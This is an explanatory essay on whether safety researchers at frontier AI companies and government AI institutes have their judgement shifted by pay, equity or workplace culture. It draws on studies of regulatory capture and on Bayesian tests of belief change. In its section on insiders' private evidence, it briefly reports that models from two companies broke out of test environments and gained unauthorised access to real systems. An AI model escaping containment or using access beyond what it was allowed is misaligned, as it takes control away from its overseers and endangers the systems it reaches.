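# Cognitive and financial capture of AI safety insiders

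## Safety insiders and the ways their views can come to match their employer's

Cognitive and financial capture of AI safety insiders is the hypothesis that people who take jobs at AI institutions to make AI safer gradually come to share those institutions' views and interests for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Some of these insiders work at frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Others work at government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which study the risks of AI for their governments.

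A safety insider is someone who works at a frontier AI company or a government AI institute and took the job at least partly to reduce risks from AI. The definition depends on motive rather than job title, so it includes an engineer who joined to protect a company's models from thieves but excludes a member of a safety team who joined only for the salary. Safety insiders include researchers who study how to make models behave as their developers intend, policy staff who draft the rules for releasing models, and some executives. People also move from companies to government. *What should you do next?*, a page by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, gives the example of Jade Leung, formerly OpenAI's governance lead and now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI institute.

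### The bet on influence from within

A company that employs a safety insider gets skilled work and perhaps some credibility with people who worry about AI. In return, the insider gets a chance to change what the company does. Every such insider is betting that these changes will reduce risk by more than their help to the company increases it.

Safety researchers have good reasons to work at AI companies. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists the companies' money, their unreleased models and the chance to inform decisions about deployment. One company's practices can also spread to others. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the "responsible scaling policy" that Anthropic created in 2023 seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar documents over the following year. These documents, called safety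 frameworks, are published policies on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework might commit a company to check whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and, if so, to hold the model back until certain protections are in place.

However, 80,000 Hours judges that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up the arrival of very powerful AI, leaving everyone less time to prepare. Safety work can have this effect too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours also advises readers not to take a job mainly to change a company's culture or decisions, though it counts such influence as a bonus.

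Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, explained his decision in an essay. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with what is known today. He still joined, because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, although he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also thinks his own work there could be worthwhile even if the company as a whole were harmful.

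Capture would damage some parts of this bet more than others. A better method for detecting deception in a model works whatever its inventor believes about her employer. But an insider who is there to object to a dangerous release, or to warn the public about it, is useful only while she can still recognise the danger. If her judgement has shifted to match the company's, the company keeps her labour and reputation but loses the check she was meant to provide. Capture would also weaken plans to quit, because they rely on the same judgement. Carlsmith writes that he hopes to admit the mistake and leave if he concludes that working at Anthropic is wrong, and 80,000 Hours tells its readers to be ready to quit.

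### From OpenAI to Anthropic

The employer can change too, as OpenAI did. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit. The goal in its founding announcement, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), was to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Within a few years its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI therefore created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit. One reason it gave was that "startup-like equity" would help it attract employees. Staff who had joined a charity's mission could then also hold a personal stake in the company's commercial success.

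Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, led by the siblings Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, previously its vice-president of safety and policy. *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021) reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees had joined the siblings by that June. Former employees told Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company". It had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the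 AI safety community, the loose network of researchers and policy specialists who work on these risks.

Five years later, Anthropic is a very different place to work. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) put its market value that evening at $1.75 trillion. The company has kept some unusual protections. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and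 can elect a majority of the board. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei nonetheless spoke of "central tensions at the heart of the company" between safety and progress.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* (2024) that companies like Anthropic grow more conventional because each new model costs so much to build that they need ordinary investors to pay for it. If so, a company can change its positions a lot without any change in what its staff believe. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2021 and has agreed with it ever since may therefore have changed her views considerably.

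### Five explanations for one change of mind

Marta, an invented insider, joins a frontier AI company to test its models for dangerous abilities. In her third month, the company plans to release a model before her team has finished checking whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Marta writes a memo against the release and argues her case in two meetings. Two years later, the company wants to release a far more capable model, again before the same kind of check is finished. This time Marta supports the release and tells a journalist that the remaining risk is acceptable. How much should the journalist's readers trust her?

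One possible explanation is **selection**, in which the institution hires and keeps people who already agree with it, so no one has to change their mind. Perhaps Marta never opposed all risky releases. The company may have chosen her over a stricter candidate because it could meet her objections, and her old standards may allow the new release. Selection also affects who is left for a journalist to interview. Suppose ten people once did Marta's job, and the six who opposed releases like this one have since resigned. The remaining four all support the release, but a reader can learn almost nothing from their agreement. 80,000 Hours warns job-seekers that although most employees who praise a company's safety work are honest, the company has selected them for their "belief in the company's decisions".

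A company can also try to select for independence. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. It is hard to know how well this works, because the question has a fairly obvious right answer and, Fore also reports, some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. If selection alone explains why Marta's views match the company's, readers can take her statement as her honest and undistorted opinion, but it is not independent support for the company, which would have found somebody to say much the same.

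Under **constraint**, the person still disagrees but is prevented or deterred from saying so or acting on it. Marta may think the release is reckless but keep quiet because she has signed an agreement, fears losing a promotion, or wants to save her influence for a worse case. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed. Restrictions are often milder. Carlsmith negotiated his before joining Anthropic, which must approve what he publishes about his work there but lets him write freely on other subjects if he speaks only for himself. He expects informal social pressure to cause some distortion anyway.

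If constraint explains Marta's support, her public statement is almost no evidence of what she thinks, though her private opinion is as informative as before. Knowing what dissent her employer tolerates helps readers judge whether constraint is the explanation. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Where a senior employee can say that, fear alone is a weaker explanation for a colleague's support, though a junior colleague may feel less free to speak.

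The next two explanations are forms of capture, which is a shift in a person's or body's judgement towards an institution's interests, caused by something other than good evidence or argument. In **financial capture** the cause is pay, equity or the prospect of a job. Equity is an ownership stake in the employer. It often comes as options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price set in advance. Anthropic's employees held options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, according to Cameron, and the company sold its shares to the public at $83, so a typical option was by then worth about $80. Such grants vest, meaning that employees earn them over time and lose the unearned part if they leave early. Coxon told Mills (2026), for *Scoop*, that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their stock vests. He left after four, and said that he no longer stood to gain from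 a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Money can also keep people in a job they have come to think is wrong, which 80,000 Hours calls "golden handcuffs". If Marta privately opposes the release but keeps silent to protect her shares, she is constrained but not captured. Financial capture has occurred only if the shares have changed her estimate of the risk. If they have, readers should discount what she says wherever the company's value is at stake, including on release dates, costly regulation and possibly a competitor's safety record. They can trust her about as much as before on other technical questions. Outside critics who invest in AI stocks may need some of the same discount because, as Carlsmith points out, they have a similar but weaker incentive.

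**Cultural capture**, also called cognitive capture, works through identity, status and relationships, so that the captured person sincerely believes the institution's view. Marta has spent two years among people she likes and admires. They find the unfinished check unremarkable, and in time she does too. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that insiders may change their minds because of the people around them rather than for reasons they would endorse. 80,000 Hours thought a complete reversal unlikely, since the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. Carlsmith has the same worry about himself because people are "quite epistemically permeable", meaning that they absorb the beliefs of those around them. A shared mood can also influence people's views. Coxon described to Mills what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could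 help to justify pressing ahead.

Marta's sincerity is no reassurance, because cultural capture produces sincere belief. Giving away her shares wouldn't help either. Readers have to discount her opinion on more subjects than they would for financial capture, because the discount applies to anything her colleagues take for granted, even when no money is at stake. Anyone who can check her arguments can still judge them on their merits, but her word alone counts for less.

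Finally, Marta may have been wrong the first time. **Legitimate updating** is a change of view justified by good evidence, including private information. Over two years she may have watched specialists try and fail to get dangerous help from a series of models, or seen new protections stop attacks that worked on the old ones. The unfinished check might matter less now because three other checks cover the same danger. If so, readers should trust her more than they did when she joined, and move some way towards her opinion even if confidentiality prevents her from showing them the data. Carlsmith declined to promise that nothing he learned at Anthropic would bring him closer to his colleagues' views, because such a promise would protect him from capture only by making him unable to learn from them.

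These explanations can all be true at once. Suppose that Marta once put the chance of serious harm from a release like this at 10 per cent and now puts it at 1 per cent. The evidence she has seen might justify a fall to 4 per cent, and her colleagues' attitudes and the value of her shares might account for the rest. She might also keep a few remaining doubts from the journalist, and the company might have promoted her over someone who still said 10 per cent. A reader who knew all this would take 4 per cent as the informed estimate. Outsiders see only the 1 per cent, and Marta herself may not be able to tell how much of the fall is due to evidence.

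A captured insider need not have lied or sold her opinion, and she may work as hard on safety as she did in her first month. Her new view may also be correct, since capture is defined by what caused her judgement to shift, and a person can reach a true belief for poor reasons. The opinion she held before she joined deserves the same scrutiny. Marta's friends may all have thought such releases reckless and would have thought less of her for doubting it. If so, her early opposition may have owed as much to the people around her and her status among them as her later support does.

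## Cultural capture in financial regulation

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulation, where economists first explained it by self-interest. George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulatory agencies tend to serve the best-organised interest groups, especially the industries they regulate. For example, a few large banks can gain or lose large sums from a rule on credit card fees, so they pay people to work on it for years, while millions of cardholders have only a few dollars each at stake and rarely organise. An industry can influence an agency without bribery. The agency may depend on the firms it regulates for its budget, face pressure from legislators whom the industry supports, or have staff who hope for better-paid jobs in the industry.

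In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as a process that repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through "the intent and action of the industry itself". Capture is weak if regulation still does some good but less than it should. For example, an agency might inspect banks too gently but still catch some frauds. Capture is strong if regulation leaves the public worse off than if it did not exist, as might happen if it persuaded savers to trust an unsound bank.

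### Why the 2008 crisis called for another explanation

American regulators made many decisions that suited the banks in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), a chapter of the same book, gives the example of Barbara Smiley, who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees she thought broke California law. During the lawsuit, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, that left Citibank bound only by the rules of South Dakota, where its credit card subsidiary was based. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. Other agencies let banks hold less capital against complex securities, and the Federal Reserve chose not to check whether certain mortgage lenders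 obeyed consumer protection law. Many of these policies contributed to the crisis.

Self-interest explains some of this. The Office of Thrift Supervision collected fees from the institutions it supervised, and it seems to have courted them by promising lax regulation. But many officials may have sincerely believed that freer markets would make credit cheaper and easier to get. In a paper for a central bankers' conference in August 2008, the economist Willem Buiter described "cognitive regulatory capture", in which officials absorb an industry's aims, interests and outlook "as if by osmosis". He gave it as a partial explanation for the Federal Reserve's response to the growing panic. Kwak tried to work out how the process Buiter compared to osmosis might happen.

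### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak argues that regulators are more likely to accept a position when it comes from someone they regard as one of their own. Experiments show that people can feel this way even about members of an arbitrary group. When researchers sort strangers into groups at random or by a trivial trait, people give more money to members of their own group, trust them more and punish them less. Trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random.

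Everyone belongs to several groups, so it matters which one a person has in mind. A bank examiner might think of herself as a civil servant, an economist or a member of the financial world. In 2010, staff setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for a visitor. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, and explained that they worked for an existing bank regulator.

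Identity also affects what officials think their job is. Someone who thinks her job is to keep markets efficient will be more open to the argument that the late-fee rule lowers the cost of credit than someone who thinks her job is to protect ordinary borrowers, even if both want borrowers to be better off. Before 2010, no federal agency had consumer protection as its main task, so few people became bank regulators to protect consumers.

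Status can influence people even when they do not identify with those they look up to. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. People also copy those of higher status, especially on questions they cannot easily judge for themselves.

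Before the crisis, banks had wealth and glamour, and several winners of the Nobel Prize in economics championed efficient markets and financial innovation. Regulators had to decide, for instance, whether to base capital requirements on value-at-risk models, which use statistics to estimate how much a bank could lose. The old rules treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The new models had been tested little in practice, but famous economists supported them. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics might reasonably have sided with the economists. Kwak accepts that academic support can be a good guide to the truth, but adds that subscribing to the latest theory also brought prestige.

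People also find it harder to act against someone they know. In November 2009 the US Treasury invited a group of bloggers to meet its officials. One blogger, Steve Randy Waldman, wrote that he had left more sympathetic to the officials, and described himself as "corrupted, a little". According to Kwak, who attended a similar meeting a few months later, cookies were the only material benefit the guests received.

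Relationships matter most when people meet often and can see what the others are doing. One study found that supermarket cashiers' speed depended on that of the colleagues directly behind them, who could watch them work, but only if they often shared shifts. Unlike most consumer groups, banks can afford to meet regulators constantly. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the US derivatives regulator, estimated that more than 90 per cent of the agency's 475 meetings over the previous five months were with large institutions or corporations.

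Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where regulators resemble and socialise with the people they regulate, where the industry has high prestige and a social purpose that regulators can share, and where the issues are so technical that it is unclear who gains from each policy. He also expects industries to rely on it more when bribes and similar inducements become illegal or difficult. It may be harder to reverse than bribery, because an official who favours banks for money would switch sides for a better offer, while one who has adopted their outlook may not know where it came from.

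Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from experiments in which people played games for money. The experiments show that group membership, status and acquaintance can affect behaviour, but not how much they influence a trained official deciding how much capital a bank should hold.

### A survey of Dutch supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, measured identity among financial supervisors. They sent an anonymous survey to everyone responsible for financial supervision at two Dutch authorities, the central bank and the Authority for the Financial Markets. The central bank, where both authors worked, monitors the health of banks, insurers and pension funds, while the Authority for the Financial Markets supervises how financial firms conduct their business. The analysis covers 254 supervisors, who had previously spent an average of 4.9 years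 in the financial industry.

In the survey, supervisors rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements measuring identification with the industry, such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". The average was 3.2, below the scale's midpoint. Similar statements measured how strongly they identified with being a supervisor. They also rated their own task performance as they thought their boss would, on items such as whether they adequately completed their duties.

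Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more (standardised coefficient 0.18). About six extra years in the industry went with a rise of about a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. Each point of identification with the industry was associated with a drop of about a tenth of a point in performance (coefficient −0.17). This second link is fragile, because the simple correlation was only −0.05 and the clearer negative link appears once the analysis controls for professional identity. The control matters because supervisors who identified with the industry also tended to identify with their profession, and those who did so rated their performance higher.

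The link between identification with the industry and performance also depended on professional identity. Among supervisors whose professional identity was well below average, the coefficients imply that performance was about a quarter of a point lower for each extra point of identification with the industry. There was almost no link among those whose professional identity was well above average. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend strengthening supervisors' professional identity, for example through courses and professional groups, instead of trying to keep them away from bankers.

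The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show change over time. People who identified with finance may have stayed in it longer, rather than coming to identify with it because of their years there. Supervisors who were struggling may have thought more fondly of their old profession. Veltrop and de Haan argue that biases from using a single questionnaire could not have created the effect of professional identity. Their argument answers one worry about self-reported data well, but it doesn't establish what caused what.

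The measure of performance is a bigger problem, because no question covered whether a supervisor had been lenient with a bank. A lenient supervisor can complete all her duties on time. If her agency were captured, her boss might even rate her more highly for being lenient.

Veltrop and de Haan write that time spent as a supervisor does not affect identification with the industry, but in their regression, those who had supervised for longer identified slightly more with it (a coefficient of 0.14). This is the paper's closest result to the experience of safety insiders, though it gets little attention there. Supervisors may gradually come to identify with the people they oversee, or those who dislike bankers may leave sooner. Only a study that followed the same people over time could distinguish between these explanations.

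### Inside the New York Fed and the IMF

In 2009, after the financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, interviewed dozens of employees of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks. According to ProPublica, he concluded that the greatest obstacle to good supervision was the New York Fed's own culture, which had become too risk-averse and too deferential to the banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who too often watered down the examiners' findings to reach a consensus.

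Examiners' deference to banks could be a sign of capture, but fear of their bosses is a constraint on what they say. Beim urged the New York Fed to hire experts willing to speak up and to encourage them to do so. This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra* later used an examiner's recordings to check whether the Fed had done this, and its host called the answer "not reassuring". Segarra was suing the New York Fed at the time, so the recordings were also one side's evidence in an employment dispute.

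The other inquiry, by the Independent Evaluation Office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), is *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), which covers 2004 to 2007. The IMF monitors its member countries' economies and is supposed to warn them of risks. In those years it gave few clear warnings of the coming crisis and largely endorsed American and British financial practices. Iceland's banking sector grew from about the size of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost ten times that size, yet in 2007 IMF staff called the country's prospects "enviable".

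The evaluators blamed groupthink, inadequate economic models and departments that did not share information, among other causes. They also described "perhaps a case of intellectual capture". IMF economists hesitated to challenge the authorities of rich countries, which had better data on their banks and employed many highly qualified economists. This resembles Kwak's account of status, except that the people who impressed the IMF were other public officials rather than bankers.

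However, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office also found that several senior staff felt that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career". Many thought there were limits to how far they could criticise the IMF's largest shareholders, and one said that "you're owned by these governments".

Officials in member countries explained the failure more simply, saying that most observers, including themselves, had missed the danger. But shared ignorance does not easily explain why the IMF was tougher on some countries than on others. In 2001 it launched an exercise to identify emerging economies at risk of a crisis. As early as 2003 or 2004, some senior staff and board members suggested including rich countries, but the IMF did not launch a version for them until 2009. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments that they were at risk. When IMF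 staff tried the new version on data available in 2006, it rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as high risk, although its designers had the benefit of hindsight. Awe, fear or an honest belief that rich countries were safe could each have produced this double standard.

### Capture or sincere belief?

Kwak concedes that cultural capture is very hard to prove, because people always have several possible reasons for their beliefs. Officials could defend deregulation with plausible arguments, and modern academic finance seemed to support it. A reasonable policy can also turn out badly, so a bad outcome doesn't show that officials were captured. Presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards also appointed some officials who already wanted fewer restrictions on banks, which is selection rather than capture. Kwak claims only that cultural capture probably helped deregulatory ideas to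 spread, not that it was the main cause.

Another difficulty is that regulators have always had friends and admired successful people, so these habits alone can't explain why they became more lenient in particular decades. Kwak answers that the pressures grew as finance became more complex, lobbying expanded and bankers' pay rose far above that of officials. This is plausible, but greater complexity would also have made honest mistakes more common.

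Regulators heard the opposing case in 2005, when the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the global system less stable. The Fed's vice-chair and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and policy did not change. Capture might explain their reaction, but so might confidence in a theory that later failed.

Kwak responds to the problem of proof by arguing that a government that guards only against bribery leaves its officials open to every other kind of influence. That is a good argument for precautions such as appointing someone to argue the other side, which would also help catch honest mistakes, but it doesn't justify calling any particular official captured. Almost anyone can make that accusation against their opponents. For example, many people cite the US Environmental Protection Agency as a regulator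 that industry has not captured, while some critics say that environmental groups have captured it. To show that culture changed an official's mind, researchers would need to know what the official believed beforehand or use a formal test for biased belief.

### From regulators to employees

A safety insider at a frontier AI company meets Kwak's conditions more fully than most bank regulators do. She works every day with the people whose decisions she hopes to influence. She may admire them and share the company's stated purpose, and she deals with technical questions that outsiders struggle to judge. If occasional meetings can sway a regulator, years in the same team should have at least as much effect. Veltrop and de Haan also expect their findings to be relevant to non-executive directors, who have to scrutinise senior managers. An insider whose job includes objecting to dangerous releases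 has a similar role.

Capture is harder to define in an employee than in a regulator. A bank regulator works for the public, so she is failing at her job if she habitually sides with banks. An employee is supposed to cooperate with her employer, and colleagues are more likely to listen to her if they see her as one of them. Kwak notes that close relationships can help regulators get information and cooperation. An AI safety employee who kept her distance to protect her judgement might not be consulted.

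Money also complicates the comparison. An AI company can openly give its safety staff shares, while a bank that gave shares to its supervisor would cause a scandal. If an employee with shares adopts the company's view, culture is therefore only one possible cause. The two influences can also work together. Kwak suggests that regulators are more comfortable acting in their own interest if they believe that free markets help ordinary people. Similarly, an employee who believes that her company is making the world safer can keep her shares without thinking less of herself.

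The Dutch finding on professional identity may not apply to every AI company. Veltrop and de Haan argue that a strong professional identity helps because supervisors and the financial sector are rival groups with conflicting demands. At a company like Anthropic, which recruited most of its early staff from the AI safety community, being a good safety researcher and being a loyal employee may feel like the same thing. A strong professional identity might then offer little protection, but it should help more where safety staff see themselves as a separate profession, with standards that do not depend on their employer.

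Staff at government AI institutes are closer to the financial case, because they work for the public. They are perhaps most like the IMF's economists, who had to assess institutions that had better data and more specialists than the IMF did. The IMF's experience suggests that assessors in this position can lose confidence in their doubts even if they feel no loyalty to the institutions they assess.

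## How to tell capture from honest learning

Insiders accused of capture can reasonably reply that they know more than their critics. An employee of a frontier AI company can use models months before the public does, read about failed experiments and see the company's plans. Honest learning should lead her to disagree with outsiders about some things. If she still agreed with them about everything after two years, she would probably be ignoring what she had seen.

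Insiders' private evidence can be important. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Any employee who learned of these incidents before the announcements had good reason to be more worried than the public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argued that it seems reckless to dismiss people who have seen unreleased models, but admitted that outsiders cannot check their warnings.

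A captured employee can give the same answer and sincerely believe it. Outsiders who cannot see her evidence can still look at how her beliefs and her colleagues' change over time, because honest learning produces some patterns far more often than others.

### Why a rational person cannot predict her own change of mind

Suppose that on her first day Marta thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that her company's approach to safety will fail. She is about to see the results of a large experiment. Good news would lower her estimate to 20 per cent, and bad news would raise it to 60 per cent. She thinks the two are equally likely, so on average she expects her estimate to be 40 per cent afterwards, the same as it is today.

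The two figures have to match. If Marta expected to end up at 30 per cent on average, she would already have reason to think the danger was that low, and should lower her credence before seeing the results. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. A Bayesian revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require, so her credences form a martingale. If π₀ is her credence now and π₁ is her credence after the next piece of evidence, then E[π₁] = π₀, where E is the average she expects, weighted by probability.

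Under this rule, Marta can change her mind a great deal, as long as she cannot predict which way her view will move on average. If she tells a friend on her first day that she expects to worry less in two years, then either she should worry less already or she expects something other than evidence to change her mind. Critics can say in advance which way capture will move people, so a predictable drift towards the employer's view would be a sign of it.

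Suppose 20 people like Marta join AI companies, and each receives separate evidence that is equally likely to be good or bad news about their company's approach. The chance that 16 or more of them move towards their company's view is about 0.6 per cent, the same as the chance of 16 or more heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. An observer who saw this happen might reasonably suspect that something besides evidence had influenced them.

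### Innocent reasons for a drift towards the company

That calculation assumes the 20 people received independent evidence, but employees of one company mostly see the same results. If all 20 read a single report that is equally likely to be encouraging or discouraging, there is a 50 per cent chance they all move towards the company's views. Their agreement is then no better evidence of bias than one person's change of mind. A better sample would include people who joined several companies in different years.

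The entrants may also have started with the wrong view. The martingale rule applies to a person's own expectations, and an observer who knows her starting view is mistaken can often predict how it will change. Suppose all 20 came from a community that exaggerates the danger. They thought good and bad news were equally likely, but good news was really 80 per cent likely. There is then a 63 per cent chance that at least 16 of them move towards the company, even if none has reasoned badly since joining.

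Counting how many people moved can be especially misleading when the danger is a rare disaster. Suppose a new employee has a 90 per cent chance of a quiet first year, which would lower her credence in failure from 40 to 36 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of seeing something alarming, which would raise it to 76 per cent. Her expected credence is still 40 per cent, because 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 76 = 40. Yet there is about a 96 per cent chance that at least 16 of 20 such employees move towards the company. The average size of the changes is a better guide, but even that can mislead in a small group, because there is a 12 per cent chance that none of the 20 sees anything alarming.

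Resignations also distort the count. Suppose 32 people join a company, and half move towards its views while the other half become more worried. If 12 of the worried half then resign, 16 of the remaining 20 will have moved towards the company's views. A fair test has to follow everyone who joined, including those who left.

Ordinary mistakes can also look like capture. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets. After a series of quiet weeks, an employee might therefore become too confident and then respond too little to a serious incident, without any influence from her pay or her colleagues.

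### Measuring how much people change their minds

Economists have used the martingale rule to test whether people are rational, even when the economists don't know what evidence those people have seen. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much a person's beliefs move with how much more certain she becomes. They measure movement by adding up the squares of the changes in her credence, π. They measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is highest at a credence of 50 per cent and falls to zero when she is sure either way. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

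Marta's experiment shows how this works. Her uncertainty starts at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Good news would reduce it to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while bad news would leave it at 0.24, so on average it falls by 0.04. Her credence moves by 0.2 either way, and 0.2 squared is also 0.04. If she went back and forth between 20 and 60 per cent every month, her total movement would keep growing without making her any more certain. An observer would have growing reason to think that she was overreacting, whatever evidence she had seen.

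In a 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who estimated the probability of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved about 20 per cent more than they should have, given how much more certain they became. Those whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. Most of the forecasters presumably had no financial interest in the answers, so similar behaviour among AI companies' staff would not be a sign of capture.

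The test is also poorly suited to detecting the steady drift that capture might cause. It works best on people who keep returning towards 50 per cent, and Augenblick and Rabin note that other tests detect drift towards one particular answer better. Suppose Marta's credence falls from 40 to 4 per cent in nine equal steps. Her total movement is only 0.014, although her uncertainty falls by about 0.20. If many of her colleagues had similar records, an observer might wonder why so few of them had met any evidence that raised their credence. But the test cannot show that a person is irrational from a single series of very small changes.

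For safety insiders, critics already know which change of view would be suspicious, so a researcher could look for a drift towards the company's stated position. She would need dated forecasts from the day each person joined, on questions precise enough to compare across years.

### Does a suspect cause discredit a belief?

Suppose such a study convinced Marta that her colleagues' attitudes had caused part of her change of mind. Should she become less confident in her new view? Philosophers call arguments for doing so debunking arguments. They cast doubt on a belief by explaining where it came from, without offering evidence that it is false.

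Many causes of belief are also good reasons. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because one remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and justifies it. By contrast, liking one's colleagues is no reason to think a model is safe.

White nonetheless doubts that a suspect cause is enough to undermine a belief. Marta may have taken an argument seriously only because her friends kept repeating it, but the argument may still be sound, and she may be able to see why. Almost everyone's views depend partly on accidents of upbringing and education. If a philosopher realises that she would hold different views had she studied at another equally good university, it is not obvious that she should give up the views she has.

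Defenders of debunking arguments can reply with higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well a person is judging her other evidence. A standard example is a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns that the thin air at her altitude may be impairing her thinking. Her arithmetic may be perfect, but she would be foolish to rely on it without an independent check. Repeating the calculation in the same thin air won't help much. Marta has a similar problem if she answers the worry about capture by rereading her company's arguments and finding them convincing again.

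How much Marta's view should count as evidence depends largely on whether she would hold it even if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks a new release is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that an independent Marta would support 90 per cent of safe releases and 30 per cent of dangerous ones. Her support should then raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the release is safe from 50 to 75 per cent. If capture had led her to support 99 per cent of safe releases and 85 per cent of dangerous ones, her support should raise that estimate only to 54 per cent.

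An objection from a captured Marta would still be very informative. She would object to 15 per cent of dangerous releases but only 1 per cent of safe ones, so if she objected, the reader should become 94 per cent confident that the release is dangerous.

A suspect cause of a belief therefore matters to the extent that it makes the belief less responsive to the truth. A critic who shows only that Marta likes her colleagues hasn't given her much reason to change her mind. If he can show that people in her position approve almost everything, she should rely less on her own approval and ask someone outside the company to check her reasoning. She still has no reason to adopt the opposite view, because even a badly captured judge is right some of the time.

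### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders rarely have dated records of what insiders believed, and Kwak faced a similar difficulty with bank regulators. Outsiders can still look for changes and differences in opinion that private evidence does not easily explain.

A change in someone's values can be a sign of capture. Test results can show Marta whether a model helps amateurs make weapons, but they can't easily show her how much risk a company should be allowed to impose on people who never agreed to it. If she used to think a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe was unacceptable and now thinks progress justifies it, secret data probably did not persuade her. She might, however, accept a risk because she has learned that refusing it would create a larger one. An observer can ask for her reasons and check whether they depend on anything she could have learned at work.

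Outsiders can also compare staff with different financial stakes. Two researchers who see the same results should reach similar conclusions, even if one owns millions of dollars in shares and the other is a contractor with none. If their opinions vary with their shareholdings, private evidence is a poor explanation for the difference. Senior staff often have both more shares and more access to confidential information, so a fair comparison would need people of similar rank.

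Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that more senior employees of AI companies are generally more concerned about human extinction. If he is right, that is evidence against the simple theory that money makes people complacent. But it is one employee's impression, and many of Anthropic's early staff were already worried when they joined.

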